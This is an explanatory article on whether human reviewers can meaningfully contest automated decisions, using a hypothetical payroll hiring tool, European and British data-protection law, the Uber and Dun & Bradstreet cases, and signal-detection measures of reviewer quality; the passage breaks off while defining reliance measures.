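# Whether human reviewers can contest an AI decision without seeing its reasoning

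## What the reviewer is asked to do and what may be hidden

In human review of automated decisions, a computer system recommends or makes a decision about somebody, and a person with formal power to change the result then checks it. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, insurers to assess claims, public agencies to rule on benefit cases, and hospitals to decide which patient a doctor sees first. *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), a notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, cites a survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in hiring over the next five years.

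The *reviewer* is the person who checks the decision, and the *affected person* is the applicant, claimant or patient it concerns. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediation of an algorithm's output by someone with both the competence and the authority to change it. An organisation can grant authority in a job description, but competence is harder to ensure because the reviewer often sees what the system concluded and not how it got there. The open question is whether a reviewer in that position can still find the wrong decisions, and whether seeing reasons would help.

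### From application to rejection

Suppose an employer advertises for a payroll officer and receives 1,000 applications. A screening tool scores each one out of 100 and recommends rejecting the 800 that score below 60. A manager must confirm each rejection before it is sent.

In the ICO's general description of such a tool, the applicant sends a CV or answers a chatbot's questions, and the system looks for certain words, skills or qualifications. It then scores, ranks or filters the application, and the employer may reject anything below a set threshold before a recruiter has looked at it. The payroll employer's process differs only at the end, where a manager reviews the score before the letter is sent.

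Errors can enter at any stage of this process. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists such errors for government systems, compiled after a workshop with officials, technologists and advocates, and almost all of the list applies to hiring. Some errors involve the applicant's data, as when the tool fails to read a scanned certificate or picks up a detail that is accurate but irrelevant to payroll work. Others are in the model before anyone applies. If the developer trained it on the employer's past hiring, and past managers seldom hired people who had spent time out of work, the model may have learned to give such people lower scores. Someone may also enter the employer's rules wrongly, so that the advert asks for "three years' experience" but the software requires three years with a single firm. The manager may misunderstand the output, taking a score of 57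 for a 57% chance of doing the job well. A tool that works on probabilities will also get some cases wrong even when nobody has made a mistake.

The threshold belongs on the list too. Somebody chose 60 as the cut-off, and it gives opposite results to applicants who score 59 and 60, even though they are for practical purposes equally good.

A manager would need 40 hours, a full working week, to confirm 800 rejections at three minutes each, but only a little over two hours at ten seconds each. A manager who spends ten seconds on each is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a model's output without examining the case. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives an example of a manager who does this with candidates in the "red" band, and notes that a successful candidate's score, profile and answers may be properly weighed in the same hiring process. The example seems realistic. ICO's *Recruitment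 rewired* draws on conversations with more than 30 employers and concludes that many probably make some hiring decisions with no meaningful human involvement, though the employers volunteered to talk and the regulator did not audit them.

A manager who takes more time can still show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. Unlike the rubber-stamping manager, who never opens the file, this manager opens it, sees the certificate that the tool missed, and confirms the rejection anyway, perhaps thinking that the tool must have found something else. The manager can't rule that out when the tool's reasoning is hidden.

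### When the tool only puts cases in order

In a variation of this case, the tool ranks the 1,000 applications instead of recommending rejections, and the manager works down from the top until the interview list is full. This is a form of *triage*, which usually means ordering cases by urgency or risk, as emergency departments do with patients. Here the applications are ordered by how promising they are.

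If the software ranks an applicant 640th who should be 15th, the manager is never asked to confirm a rejection. The error goes uncorrected because nobody opens the file. In a hospital, a patient ranked too low waits longer to see a doctor, and the harm may have happened by then. It is much easier to notice when the software ranks someone too high. If a weak applicant is ranked third, the manager interviews them within a fortnight and discovers the mistake.

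A lawsuit against Eightfold, whose hiring software Microsoft and PayPal use, alleges that the software scores applicants from zero to five on their "likelihood of success", that employers typically concentrate on the highest scores, and that lower-ranked applicants can drop out before a person has read their materials, according to HCAMag's *Lawsuit claims AI recruiter compiled covert files on job candidates*. Eightfold disputes the claims, as Kulp reports in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026). However the court rules, a review that starts from adverse decisions would miss applicants who drop out this way. To find them, a reviewer would have to open low-ranked files without being prompted.

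### A wrong result and a wrong route

Two of the 800 recommended rejections show what the manager can and cannot do from the outside.

The manager's screen shows only Marta's score, 48, and the word "reject". But the manager also has the advert and Marta's application, and comparing them takes two minutes. The advert asked for a payroll certificate and at least three years' experience. Marta has the certificate and nine years' experience, more than many of the 200 applicants who went through. The tool failed to read her certificate, which she sent as a scan, but the manager can see that the rejection is wrong without knowing why the tool recommended it. An objection like this, that the result is wrong on the facts, is an *outcome challenge*.

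Owen scored 57. He has the certificate, a little over three years' experience, and little else to set him apart. A fair-minded manager might or might not interview him. The tool took six points off for a fourteen-month gap in his employment, although the employer had told the developer to ignore gaps. Without the deduction he would have scored 63 and gone through. The manager reads the application, finds a middling candidate with a middling score, and confirms the result. Reading the application more carefully would not have revealed the deduction. Objecting to the deduction would be a *process challenge*, a claim that the tool reached its result in the wrong way because it used a forbidden factor, applied a bad rule or misread a document.

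Marta's case contains a process fault as well, the unread scan, and the manager can put her case right without ever discovering it. (The employer should still want to know. Other people's scans are presumably among the 800.)

Philosophers who study evidence make much the same distinction. A *rebutting* reason is evidence that a conclusion is false, while an *undercutting* reason removes the support for the conclusion but leaves open whether it is true. The certificate is a rebutting reason against Marta's rejection. News of the six-point deduction would be an undercutting reason, because it would show that Owen's score of 57 is poor evidence without showing that he is a strong candidate.

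Administrative law has separate institutions for the two kinds of challenge. In Australia, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller explain in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), a merits review decides whether an official made the right decision given the facts, the law and the policy, and the reviewer can make a new one. A court conducting judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful. It cannot make the new decision itself but can order the original decision-maker to do so. If Owen won a challenge of the second kind, the same manager might decide his case again and could properly rule against him.

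Marta's challenge was easy because the manager could check the result against the job's stated requirements. If there were no stated requirements and the score were a prediction of success in the job, no document in her application could refute it. Teachers in Houston were in a similar position. Their school district used EVAAS, a statistical method for predicting academic growth, to evaluate them and in a number of cases to end their contracts. The company behind it withheld the source code and methodology as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union won in court by arguing that they lacked the information to challenge the terminations meaningfully. An outcome challenge can therefore work without the model's reasoning only where the reviewer has access to the facts of the case and some standard for judging them.

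Process challenges do not always require the reasoning. If the manager could resubmit Owen's application with the gap filled and everything else unchanged, the score would rise from 57 to 63, revealing the deduction. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change to the input that would have changed the result, and Lyons and colleagues note that it can be useful without anyone examining the model's inner workings. The employer could also compare the 800 with the 200 to check whether career gaps are more common among the rejected. In *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) accept that audits of such patterns can make a system partly contestable where full explanations are unavailable.

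A manager confirming rejections one at a time usually works from a screen with no button for a rerun and no view of all 1,000 results. Somebody also has to think of the gap before using a rerun to test for it, and the rerun proves little unless the same input still gives the same output. For that reason, Landau and colleagues want agencies to control versions and keep thorough records.

### What the manager may get to see

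How much the manager could do for Owen depends on what the employer and the software company show on the screen. At minimum, they show only the output: 57, reject. Access to the application is a separate matter. The manager needs it as well as the output to overturn any wrongful rejection, and for Marta's the two are enough.

A *factor explanation* shows which inputs raised or lowered the score, for example as a ranked list or, for a medical scan, a heat map. Owen's might start at 35 points, add 20 for the certificate and 8 for experience, and subtract 6 for the employment gap. In a simple points system, those figures are the actual calculation and sum to 57. For a large neural network, separate software has to estimate them, often by changing the inputs and recording how the score moves, and the estimates can be wrong. Moreira and colleagues similarly distinguish transparent models, whose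 weights and rules people can inspect and dispute directly, from opaque ones, for which people depend on approximate explanations, audits and appeals.

The manager might instead get a *written rationale*, text in which a model gives reasons for its output, whether or not those reasons produced it. Owen's could read, "The applicant has limited experience compared with others in the pool." A language model can write such a sentence after giving its answer. It may also write a *chain of thought*, the text it generates while working towards the answer, and some systems would let the manager read that text or a summary of it.

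An *internal reading* is information that researchers take from the numbers a neural network computes between input and output, rather than from the text the model writes. For example, they might find a pattern that appears whenever an application contains a career gap. A hiring manager could not use the raw numbers, so somebody would have to turn them into a warning on the screen.

The sentence about Owen's limited experience may well be true, but it is not why he fell below 60. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the decision. This one is unfaithful, although its wording doesn't show this. Faithfulness matters less for an outcome challenge than one might expect. If the tool had given "no payroll certificate" as its reason for rejecting Marta, the manager could have checked that against the file, whether or not it was the real cause of her low score. A process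 challenge, however, depends almost entirely on faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation may leave Owen worse off than a bare number would, because it gives the manager a respectable reason for a rejection that was based on a forbidden one.

More technical information doesn't necessarily show the reviewer what determined the decision either. A factor list can omit the input that changed the outcome. A pattern inside the network may show that the model detected Owen's gap, but not that the gap affected his score.

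### Overruling and appealing

So far, only the manager has contested anything. Most writing on *contestability* is about people like Marta and Owen, and its definitions differ in how much they require.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, take contestability to mean the ability to contest, appeal or challenge algorithmic decisions. They analysed 65 submissions to the Australian government on a proposed AI ethics framework and found no agreement on whether contestability is a principle in its own right or a means to others, such as accountability. The submissions were clearer about the procedure, in which a person has to know that a decision exists and that there is a way to challenge it, and needs some explanation of it and a route to a review that ends in a new outcome. Many submitters wanted people to be able to challenge the training data and decision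 rules as well as the output, though some admitted that individuals would struggle to argue about such things.

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, sees two weaknesses in relying only on a human who steps in after the decision. Affected people may lack the information they need to use their right, and the human may bring new biases. Almada therefore treats the means to contest decisions as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. The payroll employer would have had to ask, before receiving any applications, how anyone would find out if the tool took career gaps into account.

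Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, describe contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", with a procedure that links the people affected to the people in control. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, likewise argued that the right to contest in European data protection law is more than a right to human intervention, and more than general opposition to the result.

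Moreira and colleagues propose a formal definition of contestability in two parts. The first requires that, for every decision and every person with a stake in it, there is an explanation that leads to some challenge the person is able to make. The second requires that, for every such person, there is some input on which a challenge would succeed, by correcting the decision or changing the system. The second part is weaker than it looks, because the employer could satisfy it if Owen would win with some possible application, even if it wasn't the one he sent. The first part is too strong in one respect, because a system that supplies only scores fails it, yet the manager could overturn Marta's rejection. Moreira and colleagues also write that without explainability contestation "becomes arbitrary". But checking an application against an advert was not arbitrary, and the claim is hard to reconcile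 with their own allowance for partial contestability.

None of these definitions equates the reviewer's power to overrule a decision with the affected person's power to appeal it. Lyons and colleagues call the design work "designing for contestability" when it serves expert users who question and correct a system as they work with it, and "designing for contestation" when it serves people who need to appeal against what the system did to them.

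Amsterdam's parking enforcement, which Alfrink and colleagues describe, has both powers. A camera car photographs number plates, and software checks them against a national register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector examines four photographs to see whether the software read the plate correctly and whether there was an excuse, such as unloading or waiting at a traffic light. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter. This review takes place before any fine is issued and without input from the driver. A driver who is fined then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs. Neither the inspector nor the driver is told how the software recognised the plate, but photographs are often enough to establish whether a van was unloading.

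In hiring, the applicant and the manager know different facts about the case. Marta knows that she has the certificate and can send it again. Owen knows about his gap but not that the tool deducted six points for it, so he has no ground for an appeal to state. The manager knows that the employer told the developer to ignore gaps, but has no sign that the tool counted one. If Owen appeals and the same manager reviews the same score of 57, neither of them will have seen the deduction.

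## What the law requires of a human review

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may take such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

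Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, because the decision is then not solely automated. Otherwise Article 22 applies, and one of the safeguards is a human review afterwards, if the affected person requests it.

The payroll manager confirms rejections before the letters go out. If an EU court accepted that as real participation, Marta and Owen would have no rights under Article 22. Otherwise, the employer would need one of the three justifications. A judge or regulator would first ask whether there was a decision, then whether a person took part in it, and only then what reasons the employer owes.

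### Was there a decision?

People rarely dispute that hiring decisions have a significant effect on applicants. The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of what Article 22 covers. It is harder to say which step in a process was the decision, especially when one company produces a score and another acts on it.

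A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disagreed in December 2023. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that the score can itself be the automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court was closing a loophole. The lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have owed no explanation.

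The same reasoning might apply to a tool that only ranks applications. A manager who fills the interview list from the top of the ranking draws strongly on it, and the ranking determines the outcome for an applicant in 640th place. But this is an inference from a case about credit, and a software company that processes applications on an employer's instructions is in a different legal position from a credit agency that decides for itself whom to score and how. The employer would probably remain answerable.

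The UK Information Commissioner's Office draws the line slightly differently. It treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what happens to someone or engage their rights. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the system that rejects other cards only applies that decision. A lettings platform that assesses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks the lease, has made a decision by automated means. On that approach, a filter that removes every applicant without a payroll certificate might count as the employer's own rule, but Owen's 57 would not, because the tool had to evaluate his career to produce it.

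### Did a person really take part?

Europe's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines on Article 22 that human involvement must be "not a token review" (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. Almost any company can point to an employee who meets that description on paper, so court disputes tend to be about what the employee did.

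Uber, the ride-hailing company, has lost on this point twice, on quite different facts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the first case on 4 April 2023. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a specialist risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's output. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* records that both employees had to agree, and that the lower court accepted this description as "meaningful human intervention".

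The appeal court did not accept that there had been enough human intervention for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, gives two reasons. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the judgment as calling the review "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed this driver in person before closing the account, which the court thought made human intervention sufficiently plausible.

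A two-person team, a written protocol and a unanimity rule therefore counted for little without evidence that they had changed or could have changed anything. But the court did not require the employees to know how the software had come to flag the driver. An interview is good evidence that somebody paid attention to the driver, but much weaker evidence that they could have spotted a faulty rule in the software.

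The second case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch data protection authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had automatically and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

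Uber rejects both the decision and the size of the fine. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never made permanent without human review. Uber also denies ever automating permanent removals, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. It says few drivers were affected, citing 126 in Europe whom it deactivated over ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one ground, so it is weak evidence of how many drivers Uber suspended over the whole period, and the authority has published no count of its own. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which Uber said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

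Uber has appealed. There was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities.

The fine was much larger than anything in the earlier case, but the legal question was easier. The authority found that no review had taken place, so nobody had to judge the quality of one. The 2023 ruling is the more useful precedent for an employer whose manager clicks through 800 rejections.

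Article 22 may change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* describes a European Commission proposal of November 2025 that would turn the article into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would make clear that an organisation may automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

#### The British test

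Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under these articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally take significant decisions this way if they provide safeguards. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

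The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but a minister may do so by regulations that Parliament approves. Meanwhile ICO's draft guidance sets a test of influence, authority and competence. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
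- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The requirement for human review applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because some people's cases would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as review. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

A manager who gives each rejection ten seconds fails this test. The case is harder when a manager spends three minutes on Owen's application but sees only the score. This manager has the authority and the time, and may have attended a course on how the tool works. The manager has taken into account the "factors on which the decision was based" if those are the facts in Owen's application, but not if they are what lowered his score, because the screen does not show the six-point deduction. The draft's wording allows either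 reading, and the second would make it very difficult for any organisation to rely on a review in which the reviewer sees only the score.

The Act gives some support to the stricter reading. It requires anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes it difficult for human reviewers to explain or challenge the outcome. In its much simpler example of a review that counts as meaningful, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the attendance data before issuing a warning. That manager can check the conclusion against the records, as the payroll manager could with Marta's certificate.

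None of this guidance is final. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

#### California and the EU AI Act

California defines human involvement in binding rules, and businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business uses a tool's output to make such a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This also excludes the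 ten-second manager. But the rules don't require the person to know what produced the output, so a manager who understood the scoring scale and read Owen's application properly would probably qualify.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring that reviewers receive some help in understanding a result, but it does not create a right to the reasoning in each case.

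Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### What reasons does the organisation owe?

If a decision was solely automated, Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular result. The CJEU largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

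A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court wanted to know how much more the company had to tell her. An expert appointed by the court thought the company had to disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

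The CJEU held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this, because most people could not use them. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The system's complexity did not excuse a failure to explain it. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

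The judges wrote that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it, and that these rights would not fully serve their purpose if people could not understand the reasons first. This is right for Owen, but Marta's case suggests that it is too broad for outcome challenges, since she could prove the rejection wrong with her certificate alone.

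The words "actually applied" also mean that the court requires a faithful explanation, in the sense used earlier. A plausible sentence about Owen's limited experience would not comply if the tool had marked him down for a career gap. The court's suggestion about counterfactuals is less protective than it looks, however. The employer could truthfully tell Owen that he would have passed with two more years' experience, and leave out that he would also have passed without the gap. To ask about the gap, he would need to know at least that the tool had used his employment dates.

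CK also could not tell whether the company's account was accurate, and the Austrian court had worried that a right to information would be useless if the company could supply false information. The CJEU gave her no general right to inspect the formula or other people's scores, but it held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the actual result if the result differed from what it had told her.

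Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that the information was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling excludes blanket rules like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This makes it harder for a company to use secrecy to end a dispute, and a judge may see the model's workings when neither the affected person nor the reviewer does. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

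The Amsterdam court had reached a similar position in 2023. It required information about the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, complete enough for the drivers to understand the reasons, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on that ruling and two linked ones. It too rejected trade secrecy as a ground for withholding everything. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

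In Britain, Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account, but it does not bind them.

### When a token reviewer hides the reasons

These duties to give reasons apply only when no person really took part in the decision. In the fourth Uber driver's case, the court found that the interview took the decision outside Article 22, so the claim for information about the software failed along with the claim against the decision. Uber had at least told this driver what behaviour it objected to, but Owen might learn nothing. If the manager examined Owen's application conscientiously and confirmed the rejection without ever seeing the six-point deduction,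 Owen would have received a better review than most of the 800 but would have lost his right to an explanation because of it. He could still request his personal data, which should include the score of 57, but he would not learn about the gap from the score.

A token review should not have this effect, since in law it counts as no review. But the employer classifies its own process first. If it regards the manager's clicks as human involvement, it will not tell applicants that it makes automated decisions, and it will answer Owen's request for reasons by saying that a person decided. Owen then has to dispute that from outside the company. The Uber drivers succeeded with the support of a trade union, but only on appeal, after a lower court had accepted the company's description of its own review. Many people would not know how to do this. According to PPC Land, a survey that the Dutch authority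 published in April 2026 found that almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could insist on human intervention.

Metikoš argues that the GDPR's wording does not compel this result. Article 15 requires information about automated decision-making "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, which leaves room for others. In 2020 the Austrian regulator granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. The CJEU's 2025 answer was framed around decisions within Article 22, so it did not resolve the point. In Britain, delli Santi's *Briefing* (2025) for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group urged Parliament to extend the rights to partly automated decisions, but Parliament kept them for decisions without meaningful human involvement. California's rules likewise exclude a business whose reviewers meet the definition of human involvement.

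Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills the gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human took part, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Owen could use this right even if the manager had spent a full hour on his application. But the employer must provide the explanation and may know no more than the manager does, and the explanation could describe the tool's role without revealing a six-point deduction.

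Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 14, and the postponement does not appear to cover it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which hiring tools are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 against an employer before then. Until that date, an applicant in Owen's position has to show that the manager's review was a token one. The best evidence would be the employer's log of how long each file was open, if the employer keeps one.

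## Measuring whether reviewers examine cases or only approve them

A log of how long each file was open can identify a manager who spent ten seconds on each rejection, but it is much weaker evidence about one who spent three minutes. That manager may have compared every application with the advert, or glanced at the score, answered an email and clicked "confirm". The manager's decisions should show the difference, because a manager who examines cases will overrule wrong rejections more often than sound ones.

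Average time per case and the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that the reviewer overrules, are the easiest figures for an employer to collect, but they don't measure whether the reviewer examined each case. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the British regulator's early position that risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because a conscientious reviewer of a very accurate tool will agree with it almost every time.

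Two reviewers can pass the same checklist even if one examines cases and the other only approves them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklist audits, which ask whether the reviewer has had training and knows about automation bias, with tests of whether the reviewer detects errors. Testing costs far more, and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another.

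### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose 80 of the 800 recommended rejections are wrong, meaning that the applicant meets the advert's requirements and should have had an interview. Managers A and B each review all 800 separately. Both spend three minutes on each file and overrule 40 rejections, an override rate of 5%. A's overrides are correct in 36 cases and B's in 4.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
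|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections overruled (of 80) | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong rejections confirmed | 80 | 44 | 76 |
| Sound rejections overruled (of 720) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Total errors | 80 | 48 | 112 |

Reviewer A catches 45% of the errors and wrongly overrules 0.6% of the sound rejections. Reviewer B overrules 5% of each, which is what one would expect from picking 40 files at random. The employer would have done better to send all 800 letters unread than to have B review them.

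*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for a reviewer who cannot tell a tool's good advice from its bad. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases and the reviewer follows it in a share *a*, the expected share of correct final decisions is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). Here, *a* is 0.95 and *p* is 0.90, so the expected share is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 86%. The remaining 14% are B's 112 errors. If the tool is right more than half the time, such a reviewer cannot be expected to improve on it.

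Their framework also shows that the override rate says little about how many errors remain after review. A manager who overrules 40 of these 800 recommendations could end up with as few as 40 errors, if every override corrects one, or as many as 120, if every override introduces one. That manager cannot have caught more than 40 of the tool's 80 errors. An override rate far below the tool's known error rate is therefore a bad sign, but a rate that matches it doesn't show that reviewers caught the errors.

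Time per case can mislead in both directions. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts checking the same AI-drafted brief. One finds and corrects two wrong figures in 34 minutes, while the other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who judged them only by speed would promote the second. Slow review is also weak evidence of good review. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with 290 people. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation averaged 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who received a bare recommendation, but they were not significantly more accurate.

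### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. In the payroll example, the signal is a wrong recommendation, and the manager responds by overruling it.

Imagine that each file leaves the manager with some degree of suspicion about the rejection. Sound rejections produce a range of suspicion, and for a good reviewer the wrong ones produce a higher range. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the middles of the two ranges. The *criterion*, c, marks how much suspicion the manager needs before overruling. Benk and Miller use these formulas:

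d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of wrong rejections that the manager overrules. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct rejections that the manager overrules. Z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64.

For A, Z(0.45) is −0.13 and Z(0.0056) is −2.54, which gives a d′ of about 2.4 and a c of about 1.3. For B, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0, and c is about 1.6. Both managers must be quite suspicious before they overrule a decision. The large difference between them is that A is much more likely to overrule a wrong decision than a correct one.

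The criterion matters when an employer wants to change how a good reviewer works. If A kept the same sensitivity but overruled on weaker suspicion, A might catch 60 of the 80 errors and wrongly overrule about 30 sound rejections. With the 20 missed errors, that makes about 50 mistakes, compared with 48 before, so an employer who tracked only the total would see almost no change. But 24 more qualified people would get an interview, along with about 26 more people who shouldn't have. Many employers and most applicants would accept that trade.

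Benk and Miller found a hidden shift of this kind. Their participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion. The participants were online volunteers solving 20 puzzles each, so the size of the shift may be different in a payroll office.

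The formulas have limits of their own. They assume two bell curves of equal width, and they break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which happens often in small samples. (Analysts commonly add half a case to each count to get round this.)

A single d′ for all errors can also hide poor detection of the kind that matters most here. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as signal detection, and its framework includes whether the overseer can detect the relevant cues. Owen's file contains no cue to the six-point deduction. If the screen shows only the score, a manager with a d′ of 2.4 for unread certificates will have a d′ of about zero for hidden deductions. An employer should therefore calculate d′ separately for each kind of error.

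### Errors the reviewer had already noticed

Neither figure shows why A missed 44 wrong rejections. A may not have seen that these applicants were qualified, or may have seen it and deferred to the tool. Researchers who study *appropriate reliance*, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, distinguish these two cases by asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice.

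*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two ratios for this. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their initial answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right.

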